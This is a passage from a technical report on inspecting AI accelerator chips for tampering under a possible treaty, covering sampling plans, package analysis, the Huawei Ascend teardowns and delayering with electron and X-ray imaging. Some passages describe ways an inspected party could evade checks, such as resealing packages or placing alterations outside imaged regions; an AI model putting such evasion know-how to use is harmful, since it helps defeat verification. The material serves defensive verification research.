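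Nuclear inspectorates have a similar problem, because their fast instruments miss small changes that slower ones find. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns et al., 2019) considers three ways to check whether anyone has removed fuel pins from used reactor fuel. The fastest instrument takes an experienced inspector about three seconds per fuel assembly but detects a removal only if every pin is gone. Another takes about a minute and detects the loss of 30% or more of the pins. The slowest takes about seven minutes, including placing the assembly, and detects a single missing pin.

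The plan uses the slowest instrument on as few assemblies as possible. For a pond of 2,500 assemblies and a 90% target, it assigns 379 to the slowest instrument, 543 to the intermediate one and 172 to the fastest. This works because someone who takes only a few pins from each assembly has to tamper with many assemblies to collect enough plutonium, so a modest sample will include one of them.

Changing one gate may disable a chip's security feature completely, so an attacker who makes smaller changes to each chip doesn't need to alter more chips. But subtle changes still tend to affect many chips because of how chips are manufactured. Adding gates or changing the doping of transistors generally requires the foundry's masks, which repeat the change across thousands of chips. Someone who rewires a finished chip usually has to open its package first, which leaves coarser traces.

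The verifier can therefore examine chips at two depths. It should fully strip and image a few chips from each mask set, and quickly check several hundred from the whole fleet for signs that somebody has opened or reworked them. The chips to be stripped can come from those already checked, since a chip can still be stripped after the laboratory has opened its package. Any chip with suspicious marks should also be stripped and imaged. In a fleet of 100,000 chips from two mask sets, the verifier might quickly check 230 and strip about ten of them.

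How well this plan works against single-chip alterations depends on the quick check. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the plan needs 460 chips, but only if the check's misses are accidental. If the attacker can reseal the package without visible marks and does so every time, the quick check will miss all the altered chips. Scher and Thiergart expect tampering checks to be easy if the chips are already tamper-evident, which is a reason to add such features before the chips leave the factory. A copied device key may leave no mark on the chip, in which case the sensitivity s is zero and no sample is large enough to detect the copying.

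### An estimate of 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker estimated that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation, far more than the few hundred in most of these examples. He assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, out of 2.5 billion that could be used for one. If the violation is tampering, those 10,000 to 100,000 are the altered chips. The smaller violation requires more examinations because its chips are harder to find.

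Baker adapted the formula from Shavit, whose version includes the probability that a chip used in a forbidden training run has saved evidence of it. If a chip saves one record every ten days on average and the monitoring period is 30 days, that probability is about 95%. Baker treated it as 100%, so his estimate assumes that inspectors notice every altered chip they examine. If they noticed only half, the number of chips to sample would double.

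The assumption of 2.5 billion chips is deliberately high, to test whether inspections would remain affordable if AI grew enormously. In a model of chip costs, the research organisation Epoch AI assumed total shipments of 4.5 to 5.0 million units of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell is only part of the world's stock, but 2.5 billion is at least 500 times that shipment figure. With 5 million chips and the same numbers altered, the formula gives 1,151 examinations for 10,000 altered chips and 114 for 100,000.

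In Baker's scheme for field checks, inspectors pick chips by their identifiers, the operator gives them access, and they look for tampering in the data centre or storage facility. To estimate the disruption, he assumed that each examination would put 100 chips out of use for one day. He compared the number of examinations with the roughly 140,000 items he thought the IAEA might examine each year.

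If each examination destroyed a chip, replacing 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year would cost about $4 billion to $40 billion at the B300's American price. The labour would be just as unrealistic. Shavit supposed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day, so Baker's numbers would require 58 to 580 inspectors. That pace is plausible for reading serial numbers and logs and looking for damage, but not for stripping processors layer by layer.

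Baker called the calculations extremely rough. They are useful for judging whether a worldwide system of field checks could be similar in scale to nuclear inspection, but they give little indication of how many chips a laboratory needs.

### Dividing the fleet into groups

A simple random sample may include very few chips from the site that has the altered ones. Suppose 100 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are altered, all at one small site with 1,000 chips. A random sample of 230 chips from the whole fleet has only a 21% chance of including an altered chip. A random sample of 22 chips from that site would have about a 90% chance, but the verifier doesn't know in advance which site to choose.

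In stratified sampling, the verifier divides the fleet into groups, or strata, and draws a set number of chips from each. The IAEA plans its inspections this way and assumes that the items in a stratum contain equal amounts of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where the amounts vary, which makes the sample size needed for a given chance of detection uncertain. For similar reasons, a group of chips is useful only if the chips in it have had much the same history.

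AI chips can usefully be grouped for sampling by mask set, production lot, site and age. Mask set matters most for detecting alterations made during fabrication. Sampling by production lot, a batch of wafers that go through the factory together, can reveal a substitute mask or changed process that the foundry used only briefly. Grouping by site separates the chips by who has had access to them since installation. Age matters because owners have had older chips longer, while the newest ones may come from revised masks that nobody has examined yet.

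Sampling every combination of these groups separately would require too many chips. Two mask sets, ten sites and three age groups make 60 combinations, and 22 chips from each would come to 1,320. The verifier can instead divide the chips for complete imaging by mask set and lot, and the chips for quick examination by site and age. The inspected party or the foundry may have supplied the records used to define these groups, so some chips should be drawn without regard to the groups.

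Shavit points out that if each owner is sampled separately, a government could make several companies each contribute a small part of their chips to one violation, and an audit of any single company would probably find nothing. He proposes treating all the owners as one, which for altered chips means setting M for the whole country and accepting a larger total sample.

### Using field checks to choose chips

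Field checks can help the laboratory choose chips that are more likely to be altered. Suppose 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips is altered, and inspectors apply a field check to every chip that flags 30% of the altered chips and, by mistake, 1% of the others. The check would flag 300 altered and 990 unaltered chips, so 23% of the flagged group would be altered. If teardown detects every altered chip it examines, the laboratory would need only nine chips from this group for a 90% chance of finding an altered one, compared with 230 from the whole fleet.

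Sampling from the flagged group saves no teardowns if the alteration has no effect on the field check. The flagged group would then have the same 1% share of altered chips as the rest of the fleet, and tearing down nine chips would give a 9% chance of finding an altered one. An inspected party that knew how the check worked could also scratch or overheat genuine chips to fill the flagged group with false alarms.

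For these reasons, the verifier should choose only some of the laboratory's chips from the flagged group and draw the rest at random from the whole fleet. If 1% of the fleet is altered, a 90% chance of detection even when every flagged chip is a false alarm requires 230 random chips in addition to the flagged ones. With a budget of 100 chips, 20 flagged and 80 random chips would give a very high chance of finding the alterations in the illustration. That chance would be 55% if all the flagged chips were false alarms. If the field check had flagged nothing, all 100 chips would be drawn at random and the chance would be 63%. In either case, the verifier must pick the random chips by serial number from a complete inventory and make sure that the same chips reach the laboratory.

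## Opening the package and looking for tampering after sale

A sampled chip should reach the laboratory on its original board with the heat sink still in place. Removing the package from the board melts its solder joints, which makes it hard to tell whether someone had already melted them. The laboratory therefore examines the intact board first, then removes the package, and then opens it.

This stage mainly finds alterations to individual chips, because tampering with a finished chip usually leaves marks in the solder, epoxy or silicon. A die altered during fabrication can sit in an ordinary package.

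### Tests that preserve the chip

The analysts first photograph both sides of the board at high resolution, with light from several angles to bring out scratches and differences in texture, and compare the pictures with those of a reference board. They also weigh and measure parts and look for resurfaced or reprinted markings, as SAE International's *AS6171/2A Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017) prescribes for suspected counterfeits. If they find residue around a component, they sample it now, since later steps could wash it away.

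The laboratory next runs electrical tests. The simplest is to apply a small voltage between two contacts and measure the current. If the contacts are connected through transistors or diodes, the graph of current against voltage is normally curved. A straight line suggests that something with plain resistance has bridged them. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) used this test on two packaged A12 processors from iPhones. One produced a straight line, indicating a short circuit. The other produced the normal curve, and thermal imaging sensitive to ten millionths of a degree found no hot spot in it.

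An added component or a broken connection can change these curves or the current a chip draws when idle. Laboratories that look for counterfeits also compare leakage, speed and threshold voltage across many parts and flag the outliers. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes this method as faster than detailed imaging. These measurements would not reveal a few altered gates, and neither would the power fingerprints taken in a field check.

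In acoustic microscopy, the laboratory sends ultrasound through water into the package and records the echoes. Sound reflects where one material meets another, and most strongly at a thin layer of air. The images therefore show cracks, voids and delamination (separated layers). Reheating a package can cause all three. The method works less well on stacked memory, because each thin die adds its own echoes and those from the lower dies overlap.

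X-ray tomography shows the inside of the package in three dimensions. The instrument takes many X-ray images while it turns the sample, and a computer combines them into a model that analysts can slice in any direction. For a whole accelerator package, the resolution is typically several micrometres or worse. The model shows the number and position of the dies, the solder joints, and any component hidden under another, but not the circuits.

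More powerful X-ray methods can image some of a chip's wiring, but they work on small samples. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) cites instruments based on electron microscopes that resolve 100 to 150 nanometres after more destructive preparation. The finest wires in an AI chip are narrower than that. The team's own instrument took about 240 hours to collect the data for a single region with its previous detector. Synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, give sharper images faster, but a laboratory cannot count on access to one. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) quotes an earlier assessment that X-ray imaging of all a chip's metal layers is promising but still at an early stage.

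Tomography should come last among these tests, because X-rays can alter the charge that flash memory uses to store data. The A12 study did it last and classed it as destructive because of the radiation. A verification laboratory should read the stored firmware, keys and settings before X-raying the chip, because they are evidence.

Photographs and electrical tests are quick enough to use on the several hundred chips needed to search for alterations to individual chips. Tomography is slower, and if one scan took four hours, 230 scans would occupy an instrument for 38 days. The laboratory might therefore scan only chips that other tests had flagged, plus a few chosen at random. Chips that pass without being opened could in principle return to service, which would greatly reduce the cost of a large sample, but their owner might refuse to reinstall them after a rival's laboratory had handled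 them.

### Opening an accelerator

Analysts have routine ways to open an ordinary chip. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components* (Lilani, Devaney and colleagues, 2025) describes dissolving a plastic package with nitric acid, sulfuric acid or a mixture, burning the plastic away with a laser, and mechanically cutting open metal cans. In a traditional plastic package, the circuits face upwards and thin wires connect them to the outside, so removing the plastic over the die exposes them. Analysts can then photograph the circuits, read the markings on the die and examine details in a scanning electron microscope.

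Opening an AI accelerator the same way would expose only the back of the face-down processor. Thousands of tiny solder bumps connect its circuits to the interposer, the piece of silicon that carries wires between the processor and the memory. Hardened epoxy fills the gaps between the bumps. The interposer sits on a larger base of plastic and copper, which connects to the circuit board.

After removing the heat sink and any lid, the laboratory can photograph the backs of the dies and image the circuits through the silicon in infrared. It then has to choose how to take the package apart. Grinding upwards from below exposes the processor's wiring but destroys the base and the interposer. Softening the epoxy and lifting the processor off may save the interposer, but can crack the die or tear its top layers. Grinding down from the back removes the transistors before it reaches the wiring. If the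 laboratory has several chips with the same alteration, it can open each in a different way. If it has only one, it gets a single attempt, so it should image each part before destroying it.

Opening the package is harder because silicon, copper, solder and epoxy expand by different amounts when heated. A large package therefore bends as it warms, and a die under stress can break when the analysts release it. Acid may also damage the copper in an accelerator's joints, as Lilani and colleagues warn that it attacks copper wires more readily than gold or aluminium ones.

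A memory stack holds eight, twelve or more memory dies, each tens of micrometres thick, above a base die that manages the stack's connections. The laboratory has to remove every memory die to reach the base die from above. The base die and the interposer both matter to a verifier because data travel through them between the processor and its memory.

Packages with more dies take more work to inspect. Huawei's original Ascend 910 accelerator has a processor, a separate die for input and output, four memory stacks and two dummy dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. Dummy dies are pieces of silicon that fill space and support the package but have no working circuits. A verifier should confirm that they are blank, which infrared imaging can do fairly quickly.

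### Telling tampering from repair

Data centres and their suppliers routinely repair boards, so signs of later work alone do not show tampering. The table lists the main traces with an innocent explanation for each.

| Trace | How the laboratory finds it | Innocent explanation | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder melted a second time | X-rays show voids and misshapen joints; a microscope shows leftover flux | Authorised board repair | No recorded repair involved those joints |
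| Replaced component | Photographs, X-rays and analysis of its materials | Replacement of a failed part | It matches no approved supplier's version |
| Added part | Photographs; X-rays if another part covers it | A correction the manufacturer made to the board | It appears in neither the design nor the manufacturer's change notices |
| Thinned silicon | Infrared or acoustic measurement of thickness; microscopy of the surface | Factories thin whole wafers evenly | One area of the die is thinner than the rest |
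| Cut or deposit from a focused ion beam | Electron microscopy shows its shape; chemical analysis shows foreign elements | Designers test corrections on prototypes this way | It is in a chip sold as a normal product |

Resoldering is the most ambiguous trace because it is the most common. If 5% of a fleet's boards had been repaired, a random sample of 230 would include about 12 repaired boards. The laboratory can learn what an authorised repair looks like by asking the vendor for boards repaired in the vendor's own workshops. A matching repair record also helps, but if the inspected party wrote it, the laboratory should still check that the replacement is the approved part.

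Years of heating and cooling during use can also open cracks and voids in a package that nobody has tampered with. SAE International's *AS6171/6 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Acoustic Microscopy* (2016) says that such features can indicate poor handling, poor storage, alteration or earlier use. The reference chips should therefore include some that have run for about as long as the sampled ones.

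Changes to the silicon itself are easier to interpret. A focused ion beam (FIB) cuts or deposits material at nanometre scale. Many of these instruments fire gallium ions, some of which stay in the surface, and they deposit metals such as platinum or tungsten from a gas. Gallium and platinum are unusual in the wiring of an AI chip, but tungsten is common there, so an analyst has to consider its location as well as its presence. Work on a face-down chip that is still in its package normally goes through the back of the die, so a local hollow there shows where to look.

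Ordinary board repair doesn't involve cutting wires on a die. The most likely innocent explanation for cut wires is that the chip is a prototype or a failure analyst's specimen that ended up in the fleet, and the designer should be able to identify it by serial number. The laboratory's own tools also thin silicon and cut with ion beams, so it must photograph and measure the back of each die before using them. Otherwise the inspected party could plausibly blame the laboratory for any thinning or cuts it found.

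Inspection at this stage cannot detect electronic changes to settings, fuses or firmware, so the laboratory has to look for them in the chip's stored data.

### Existing standards and their error rates

Laboratories already follow written procedures for much of this work. The US military standard MIL-STD-1580 has governed destructive physical analysis of electronic parts since 1980. It is meant to find poor materials and workmanship before parts go into aircraft, spacecraft or weapons. Lilani and colleagues give its minimum sample as 2% of a production lot or five parts, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of 30, though laboratories most often examine one to five. Samples of this size are suited to finding defects that most of a lot shares. But if only 1% of the parts were altered, a sample of 30 would have a 26% chance of including an altered part, and a sample of five about a 5% chance.

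The *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), from the engineering society SAE International, is closer to what a verifier needs because it is meant for cases where somebody may be trying to deceive the buyer. It applies to parts with no reliable record of custody back to the manufacturer. Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, counts 69 defects that may indicate a counterfeit, such as traces of an earlier marking or a missing wire.

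The laboratory selects its tests according to risk, and the standard sets a target for the average confidence that these tests will detect the relevant defects. A presentation by CALCE (2017), a reliability research centre at the University of Maryland, gives the targets as 90% for critical risk, 80% for high risk and 65% for moderate risk.

PJLabs' *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors who accredit laboratories, sets out rules that a verifier could adopt with few changes. The laboratory starts with the cheapest, easiest and most effective tests. If it judges one part in a lot to be a suspected counterfeit, it stops testing that lot, and the customer decides whether to continue. In its report, the laboratory must state whether it compared the parts with an authentic sample, with published specifications or only with each other, and describe the limits of its instruments.

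As of September 2022, AS6171 did not cover tampered parts, which Azarian defines as parts deliberately altered to perform a hidden function or depart from their expected behaviour. According to Das (2026), in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, a full update that would cover tampering and complete boards was still in progress in April 2026. A ballot on one new method, netlist assurance, had closed without disapprovals. In this method, analysts strip and image the die, recover the chip's netlist, and search it for unwanted behaviour.

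The confidence targets are projections, and laboratories often do worse in practice. In round-robin tests, several laboratories examine the same parts and the organisers compare their answers. Foster (2022), of the US Defense Logistics Agency, reported false positive and false negative rates of up to 64% in such tests, with typical rates above 10%. Laboratories with high staff turnover were less accurate, and results improved from year to year as laboratories received feedback.

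Errors at these rates would force a verifier to examine more chips and investigate false alarms. When 1% of a fleet is altered, the verifier needs a sample of 230 chips. That number would grow to 255 if the laboratory missed 10% of the altered chips it examined, and to 639 if it missed 64%. If the laboratory wrongly flagged one genuine chip in ten, a sample of 230 unaltered chips would produce about 23 false alarms. Each would need a much more thorough examination before anyone could responsibly accuse the inspected party.

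CALCE ran a blind study of counterfeit detection from 2019 to 2020. In the part that used the AS6171 standard, laboratories received five types of component, including relabelled parts and clones (unauthorised copies). Richman (2022) reported that the standard's methods found both kinds of counterfeit when laboratories followed them, and that external inspection was particularly effective. But the defects reported varied substantially between laboratories. In *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods*, Richman, Azarian and colleagues (2025) found that two of the cloned part types had few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could correct.

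These error rates are most useful as a warning that trained analysts disagree even about fairly simple parts. They do not give a detection rate for tampered AI accelerators, because a relabelled part or a clone often differs from the genuine one in many ways, whereas an altered accelerator may be genuine except for one change.

### The Huawei Ascend teardowns

Commercial laboratories have taken AI accelerators apart, and companies and governments have acted on their findings. In 2024 the Canadian semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. The processor was apparently an Ascend 910B, then among Huawei's most advanced AI chips. TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the die. American export restrictions had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020.

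Analysts measure features left by a foundry's manufacturing process, such as the thickness of the wiring layers and the dimensions of transistors and memory cells, and compare them with those of chips whose maker they already know. TechInsights had a close comparison because it had analysed the original Ascend 910. Its *Featured Report Analysis* lists that chip's TSMC process, wiring layers and memory cells among the subjects covered.

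Layout photographs can show that two designs differ, but they were a weaker guide to who made the chip, because two foundries can make similar-looking designs. Tom's Hardware had earlier compared die photographs, noted that the 910B had fewer cores than the 910, and attributed the 910B to SMIC, China's largest foundry. That attribution may still have been correct for some 910Bs, since a teardown identifies the maker of only the chips examined.

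The finding did not show how the die had reached Huawei. Heise online listed three possibilities: Huawei had stockpiled dies before the ban, TSMC was still supplying it directly or through another company, or SMIC had copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected. Huawei denied ever launching the 910B, and TSMC said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it impossible for Huawei to pass such a complex design through an intermediary unnoticed.

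TSMC told the US Department of Commerce about a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Huawei processor, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. The customer was reportedly Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC suspended shipments to it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, later called Sophgo a front company through which Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024.

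Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* explains that the discovery led to an American regulation in early 2025, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that chips made with processes of roughly 16 nanometres or below are controlled AI processors, which need an export licence unless an exemption applies. According to the same article, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Moolenaar wrote that foundries had generally complied anyway, and asked the government to make clear that the licence requirement still applied.

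In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had completed its first analyses of the newer Ascend 910C. That October it reported that multiple samples contained dies from TSMC and components from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, including an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). A laboratory that examined only the processor would not have found evidence of all these suppliers.

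These teardowns were done to find out where the chips came from, which is easier than finding out whether somebody has tampered with them. A foundry's process leaves its features all over a die, so analysts can measure almost any undamaged area without needing the designer's layout file. A hardware Trojan may occupy one tiny area, and analysts can recognise it only if they know what should be there.

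A teardown can only partly establish a chip's origin. Notebookcheck reported that TSMC responded to the 910C finding by saying the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product or more advanced technology. A laboratory can check whether the two dies share a layout and a process, but it would probably need date markings and production records to establish when TSMC made them.

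## Stripping and imaging the silicon

After opening the package, the laboratory removes a thin layer of the die, photographs the surface underneath and repeats both steps until it has a picture of every layer it needs. The transistors and finest wires are far smaller than a wavelength of visible light, so the laboratory takes most of the pictures with a scanning electron microscope (SEM).

Most published research on stripping and imaging chips covers older ones. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, the recovery of a circuit from a finished device. The papers on stripping and imaging mostly used chips of the 180- to 28-nanometre generations, introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four of them dealt with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors in today's AI accelerators, and none with the gate-all-around transistors that followed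 in about 2022. The review left out technical reports, and commercial and government laboratories publish little of their work, so the best laboratories may be well ahead of the published research.

### Removing the layers

The laboratory often begins by cutting through one chip from top to bottom and examining the cut edge, which shows the material and thickness of every layer. These measurements can also identify the manufacturing process, and analysts need them to plan the stripping (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026, *CRESS*). Cutting destroys the chip, so if the laboratory suspects that somebody altered one particular chip, it should cut a different chip of the same type.

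Analysts usually combine several ways of removing material. Polishing grinds the die against a fine abrasive. It is quick, but the edges wear faster than the middle, and copper wears at a different rate from the insulation around it. In wet etching, a liquid dissolves one material and leaves most others intact, although it also etches sideways under structures the analysts want to keep. Plasma etching uses a reactive gas and works mostly downwards. In ion milling, a beam of ions knocks atoms off the surface, which is slow but gives good control over depth.

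Keeping the surface flat is the hardest part. The lowest wiring layers are only tens of nanometres thick, while a square die with the area of Nvidia's H100, 814 square millimetres, would be 28.5 millimetres wide. To stay within a 30-nanometre layer across the whole die, analysts have to keep the surface level to about one part in a million. If it tilts, one side of the picture shows the intended layer and the other side shows the layer above or below. Karadağ and colleagues write that uneven removal can leave material that distorts the picture, or mill or etch away parts of the layer.

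The analysts also have to know when to stop removing material. They can check the surface in an optical or electron microscope, or use ultraviolet spectroscopy to recognise the material they have reached. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) calls equipment that measures or estimates the remaining thickness essential for modern chips. Some instruments combine an electron microscope with a focused ion beam, so the die can stay in the vacuum chamber between removal and imaging. According to *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023), such instruments have made this approach more practical for large areas.

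Removing a layer is irreversible and a mistake in one step spoils the next, so Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several copies of the same chip. But an individually altered chip has no copies, so polishing too deeply at the altered spot would destroy the evidence.

### Photographing a layer and joining the pictures

The microscope moves its beam across the surface point by point and measures the electrons that come back. Some are backscattered electrons, which bounce off atoms in the chip. Heavier atoms return more of them, so copper wires look bright against the insulation, and analysts prefer these electrons for imaging metal layers. Others are secondary electrons, which come from the outermost few nanometres and show the surface's relief, so they are more useful for imaging transistor gates.

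Poor beam settings can ruin a picture of a well-prepared surface. If the voltage is too high, the electrons penetrate too deeply and wires from the next layer show through. If the beam spends too little time on each point, the picture is grainy. Leftover insulation also distorts the image by collecting electric charge, which deflects the beam, and a speck of dust can cover dozens of gates. Analysts can average repeated scans to reduce the grain, but this takes more time and does not help with dust or charging.

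An SEM sees only a small area at a time, so it photographs each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. Hepp and colleagues mention up to 1,000 tiles, but one layer of a large accelerator with an 814 mm² die takes about 630,000 if each tile is 40 micrometres wide and overlaps its neighbours by a tenth. Software positions each tile by matching the overlaps, then adjusts the whole mosaic to spread out the remaining errors. Finally, it picks matching points on neighbouring layers and stretches the images until the vias of one layer line up with the wires of the next.

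Regular patterns make stitching the image tiles together unreliable. Where identical wires run side by side every 30 nanometres, a tile that is 30 nanometres out of place still seems to fit, but each of its wires lines up with the wrong wire in the next tile. A verifier with the layout file can correct many such errors because the file shows where the wires should be. Smaller errors are common even in good data. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) had to compensate for stitching errors and for slight stretching and rotation in a public set of chip images before comparing cells.

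### Working from the front or the back

Analysts who start from the front remove the thick upper wires first and reach the transistors last. Any unevenness they cause carries over into the next layer, so the surface tends to be most uneven where the circuits are smallest. Analysts who start from the back thin the silicon until they reach the transistors, photograph them, and can then continue into the lowest and finest wires. The processor in an accelerator is mounted face down, so the back is also the side the laboratory reaches first.

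The risk in working from the back is uneven thinning. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* stresses that the remaining silicon must be as even as possible to preserve the transistors, and because SEM images are very sensitive to the thickness of the material at the surface.

Dorschel and colleagues used public images taken from the back of four chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Vias appear as bright dots, the trenches that isolate transistors as grey areas, and the silicon as a dark background. Different standard cells usually have different patterns of vias, so one such image can show which cell is where. The laboratory also has to image the wiring to find out how the cells connect.

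The images at 28 nanometres, the smallest size, were much noisier. A simple brightness threshold was enough to find vias in the other three chips but did not work well on this one, so Dorschel and colleagues used a method that was more than ten times slower. Ordinary images also do not show doping. Other microscope techniques can, but the team expects it to be expensive and difficult to get uniformly good images of this kind across a whole die.

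A laboratory with two chips from the same mask set can strip one from the front and the other from the back. The chip stripped from the front should give better pictures of the upper wires, and the one stripped from the back should give better pictures of the transistors and lowest wires.

### How long the scanning takes

The scanning time for a layer is the number of pixels divided by the microscope's speed. Karadağ and colleagues report that the best settings differ between instruments even for the same layer of the same chip, so neither pixel size nor speed has a standard value. For illustration, the calculations below assume pixels 5 nanometres wide and a speed of 20 million pixels a second, or 50 nanoseconds per pixel.

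An 814 mm² die then has about 3.3 × 10¹³ pixels in each layer, which take 19 days to scan. A security block of 2 mm², also an assumed size, has 8 × 10¹⁰ pixels and takes 67 minutes. The table shows how strongly scan time depends on pixel size.

| Area | Pixel width | Pixels per layer | Scanning time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole die, 814 mm² | 50 nm | 0.33 trillion | 4.5 hours |
| Whole die, 814 mm² | 5 nm | 33 trillion | 19 days |
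| Whole die, 814 mm² | 2.5 nm | 130 trillion | 75 days |
| Security block, 2 mm² | 5 nm | 80 billion | 67 minutes |
| Security block, 2 mm² | 2.5 nm | 320 billion | 4.4 hours |

The assumed pixel size may be too coarse for the finest layers. A wire 15 nanometres wide would cover only three pixels, which leaves little margin in a noisy image. Averaging four scans would take four times as long. The time estimates also exclude stripping, cleaning, moving between tiles and retaking failed images.

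Scanning 15 layers at 5 nanometres per pixel would take about 280 days for the whole die and 17 hours for the block. The laboratory can save time by using larger pixels on the upper layers, where the wires are much wider. If only the lowest six layers needed 5-nanometre pixels and the laboratory could scan the other nine at 50 nanometres, the whole die would take about 115 days.

The contact layer, which joins the transistors to the lowest wires, needs higher magnification. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that imaging it well costs 16 times as much as imaging a metal layer. Pixels a quarter as wide would account for that factor, because covering the same area would take 16 times as many. Under the assumptions above, scanning the contact layer at that resolution would take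 about 300 days for the whole die and 18 hours for the block.

### Imaging only the security block

A verifier might image only the security block, which occupies about 1/400 of the die. The layout file shows where to find it, and a small area is easier to keep flat. Scanning it is also fast enough that the laboratory could repeat doubtful images or examine several chips.

The main drawback of imaging only part of the chip is that an attacker can put the alteration outside that region. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2024), in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits*, point out that analysts often do not know where a compromised part is before imaging, so they cannot reliably choose the right region. For example, a few extra gates in the memory controller could let a program read data that the security features should protect, while the security block would still match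 its design.

An attacker could also make the rest of the chip ignore the block. For example, if the block sends a signal to stop the processor when it finds firmware with an invalid signature, one changed gate outside the block could hold that signal at "continue". To rule this out, the laboratory has to follow every important wire from the block to its destination, including those for resets, test access and power, which expands the area to image well beyond 2 mm². The block's boundary is hard to draw on Nvidia's processors because the component that handles security also has other functions.

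An alteration to a mask set appears on every chip made with it, so the verifier can search more of the die by imaging different areas on different chips. If the laboratory images the security block and another 20 mm² on each chip, and never repeats an area outside the block, ten chips cover about a quarter of the rest of the die. At the assumed speed, the extra area adds about 11 hours per layer on each chip. An attacker who doesn't know which areas the verifier will choose can't be sure of avoiding them. If only one chip was altered, the verifier can find the alteration only by imaging the altered area on that chip.

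### Scanning in parallel

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to speed up the work, which a laboratory could use together.

The laboratory could work on all layers at once by stripping each copy of a chip to a different depth. As the sampling calculations showed, this requires up to 100 chips and finds only alterations that the copies share. Scanning 100 layers of the whole die at 5 nanometres per pixel would take 19 days with 100 copies and 100 microscopes, compared with more than five years if the layers were scanned one after another.

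The laboratory could also scan the same layer on several chips at once. Baker and colleagues expect it to need several copies of each layer to remove noise, and scanning them together avoids a delay. Using three copies of each layer would triple the number of chips and microscopes needed. Software that averages the images treats anything present in only one copy as noise, so it could erase an alteration to a single chip along with the dust. The analysts should keep the separate images and investigate any differences between them.

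Finally, the laboratory could divide up a single layer, for example by cutting the die into pieces for different microscopes. A saw cut 30 micrometres wide across a die of this size destroys nearly 1 mm² of circuits, so the laboratory would need a second chip, cut along different lines, to image the circuits lost from the first.

Another way is to use a microscope with many electron beams. Zeiss has built commercial instruments with 61 and 91 beams. If each of 91 beams scanned 20 million pixels a second, one layer of the whole die would take about five hours and 15 layers about three days. This could make full imaging realistic, but all the beams share one focus, so an uneven surface is a bigger problem than in an ordinary SEM. These instruments also form images from secondary electrons, whereas analysts prefer backscattered electrons for metal layers.

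Baker and colleagues mention machines with 260,000 beams as a sign of what may be possible. Those machines write patterns on the masks used to make chips, so they only have to aim their electrons. A microscope must also collect the electrons returning from each beam and keep them separate from those of other beams, so the number is weak evidence of how many beams a microscope could have. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all three kinds of parallel work would be expensive, because the work would need more equipment, more sophisticated equipment or more chips.

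### Imaging with X-rays

X-rays pass through many layers, so they can in principle show a chip's wiring without any stripping. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the RAVEN programme (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) to develop a tool that could image every layer across one square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in less than 25 days. At that rate, an 814 mm² die would take about 204 days and a 2 mm² block 12 hours. Published three-dimensional X-ray scans are far slower.

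The sharpest images come from ptychography at synchrotrons. Researchers move the sample through a narrow X-ray beam in small, overlapping steps and record how it scatters the X-rays at each position. A computer then works out which structure would produce all the recorded patterns. Because no lens forms the image, the imperfections of X-ray lenses do not limit the resolution.

*State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes an early experiment at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The team thinned a 110-nanometre chip from the back to 10 micrometres and scanned an area of 500 by 290 micrometres in 70 minutes, at a resolution of 40 nanometres. The flat image superimposed all the layers, so it could not show which layer a wire belonged to.

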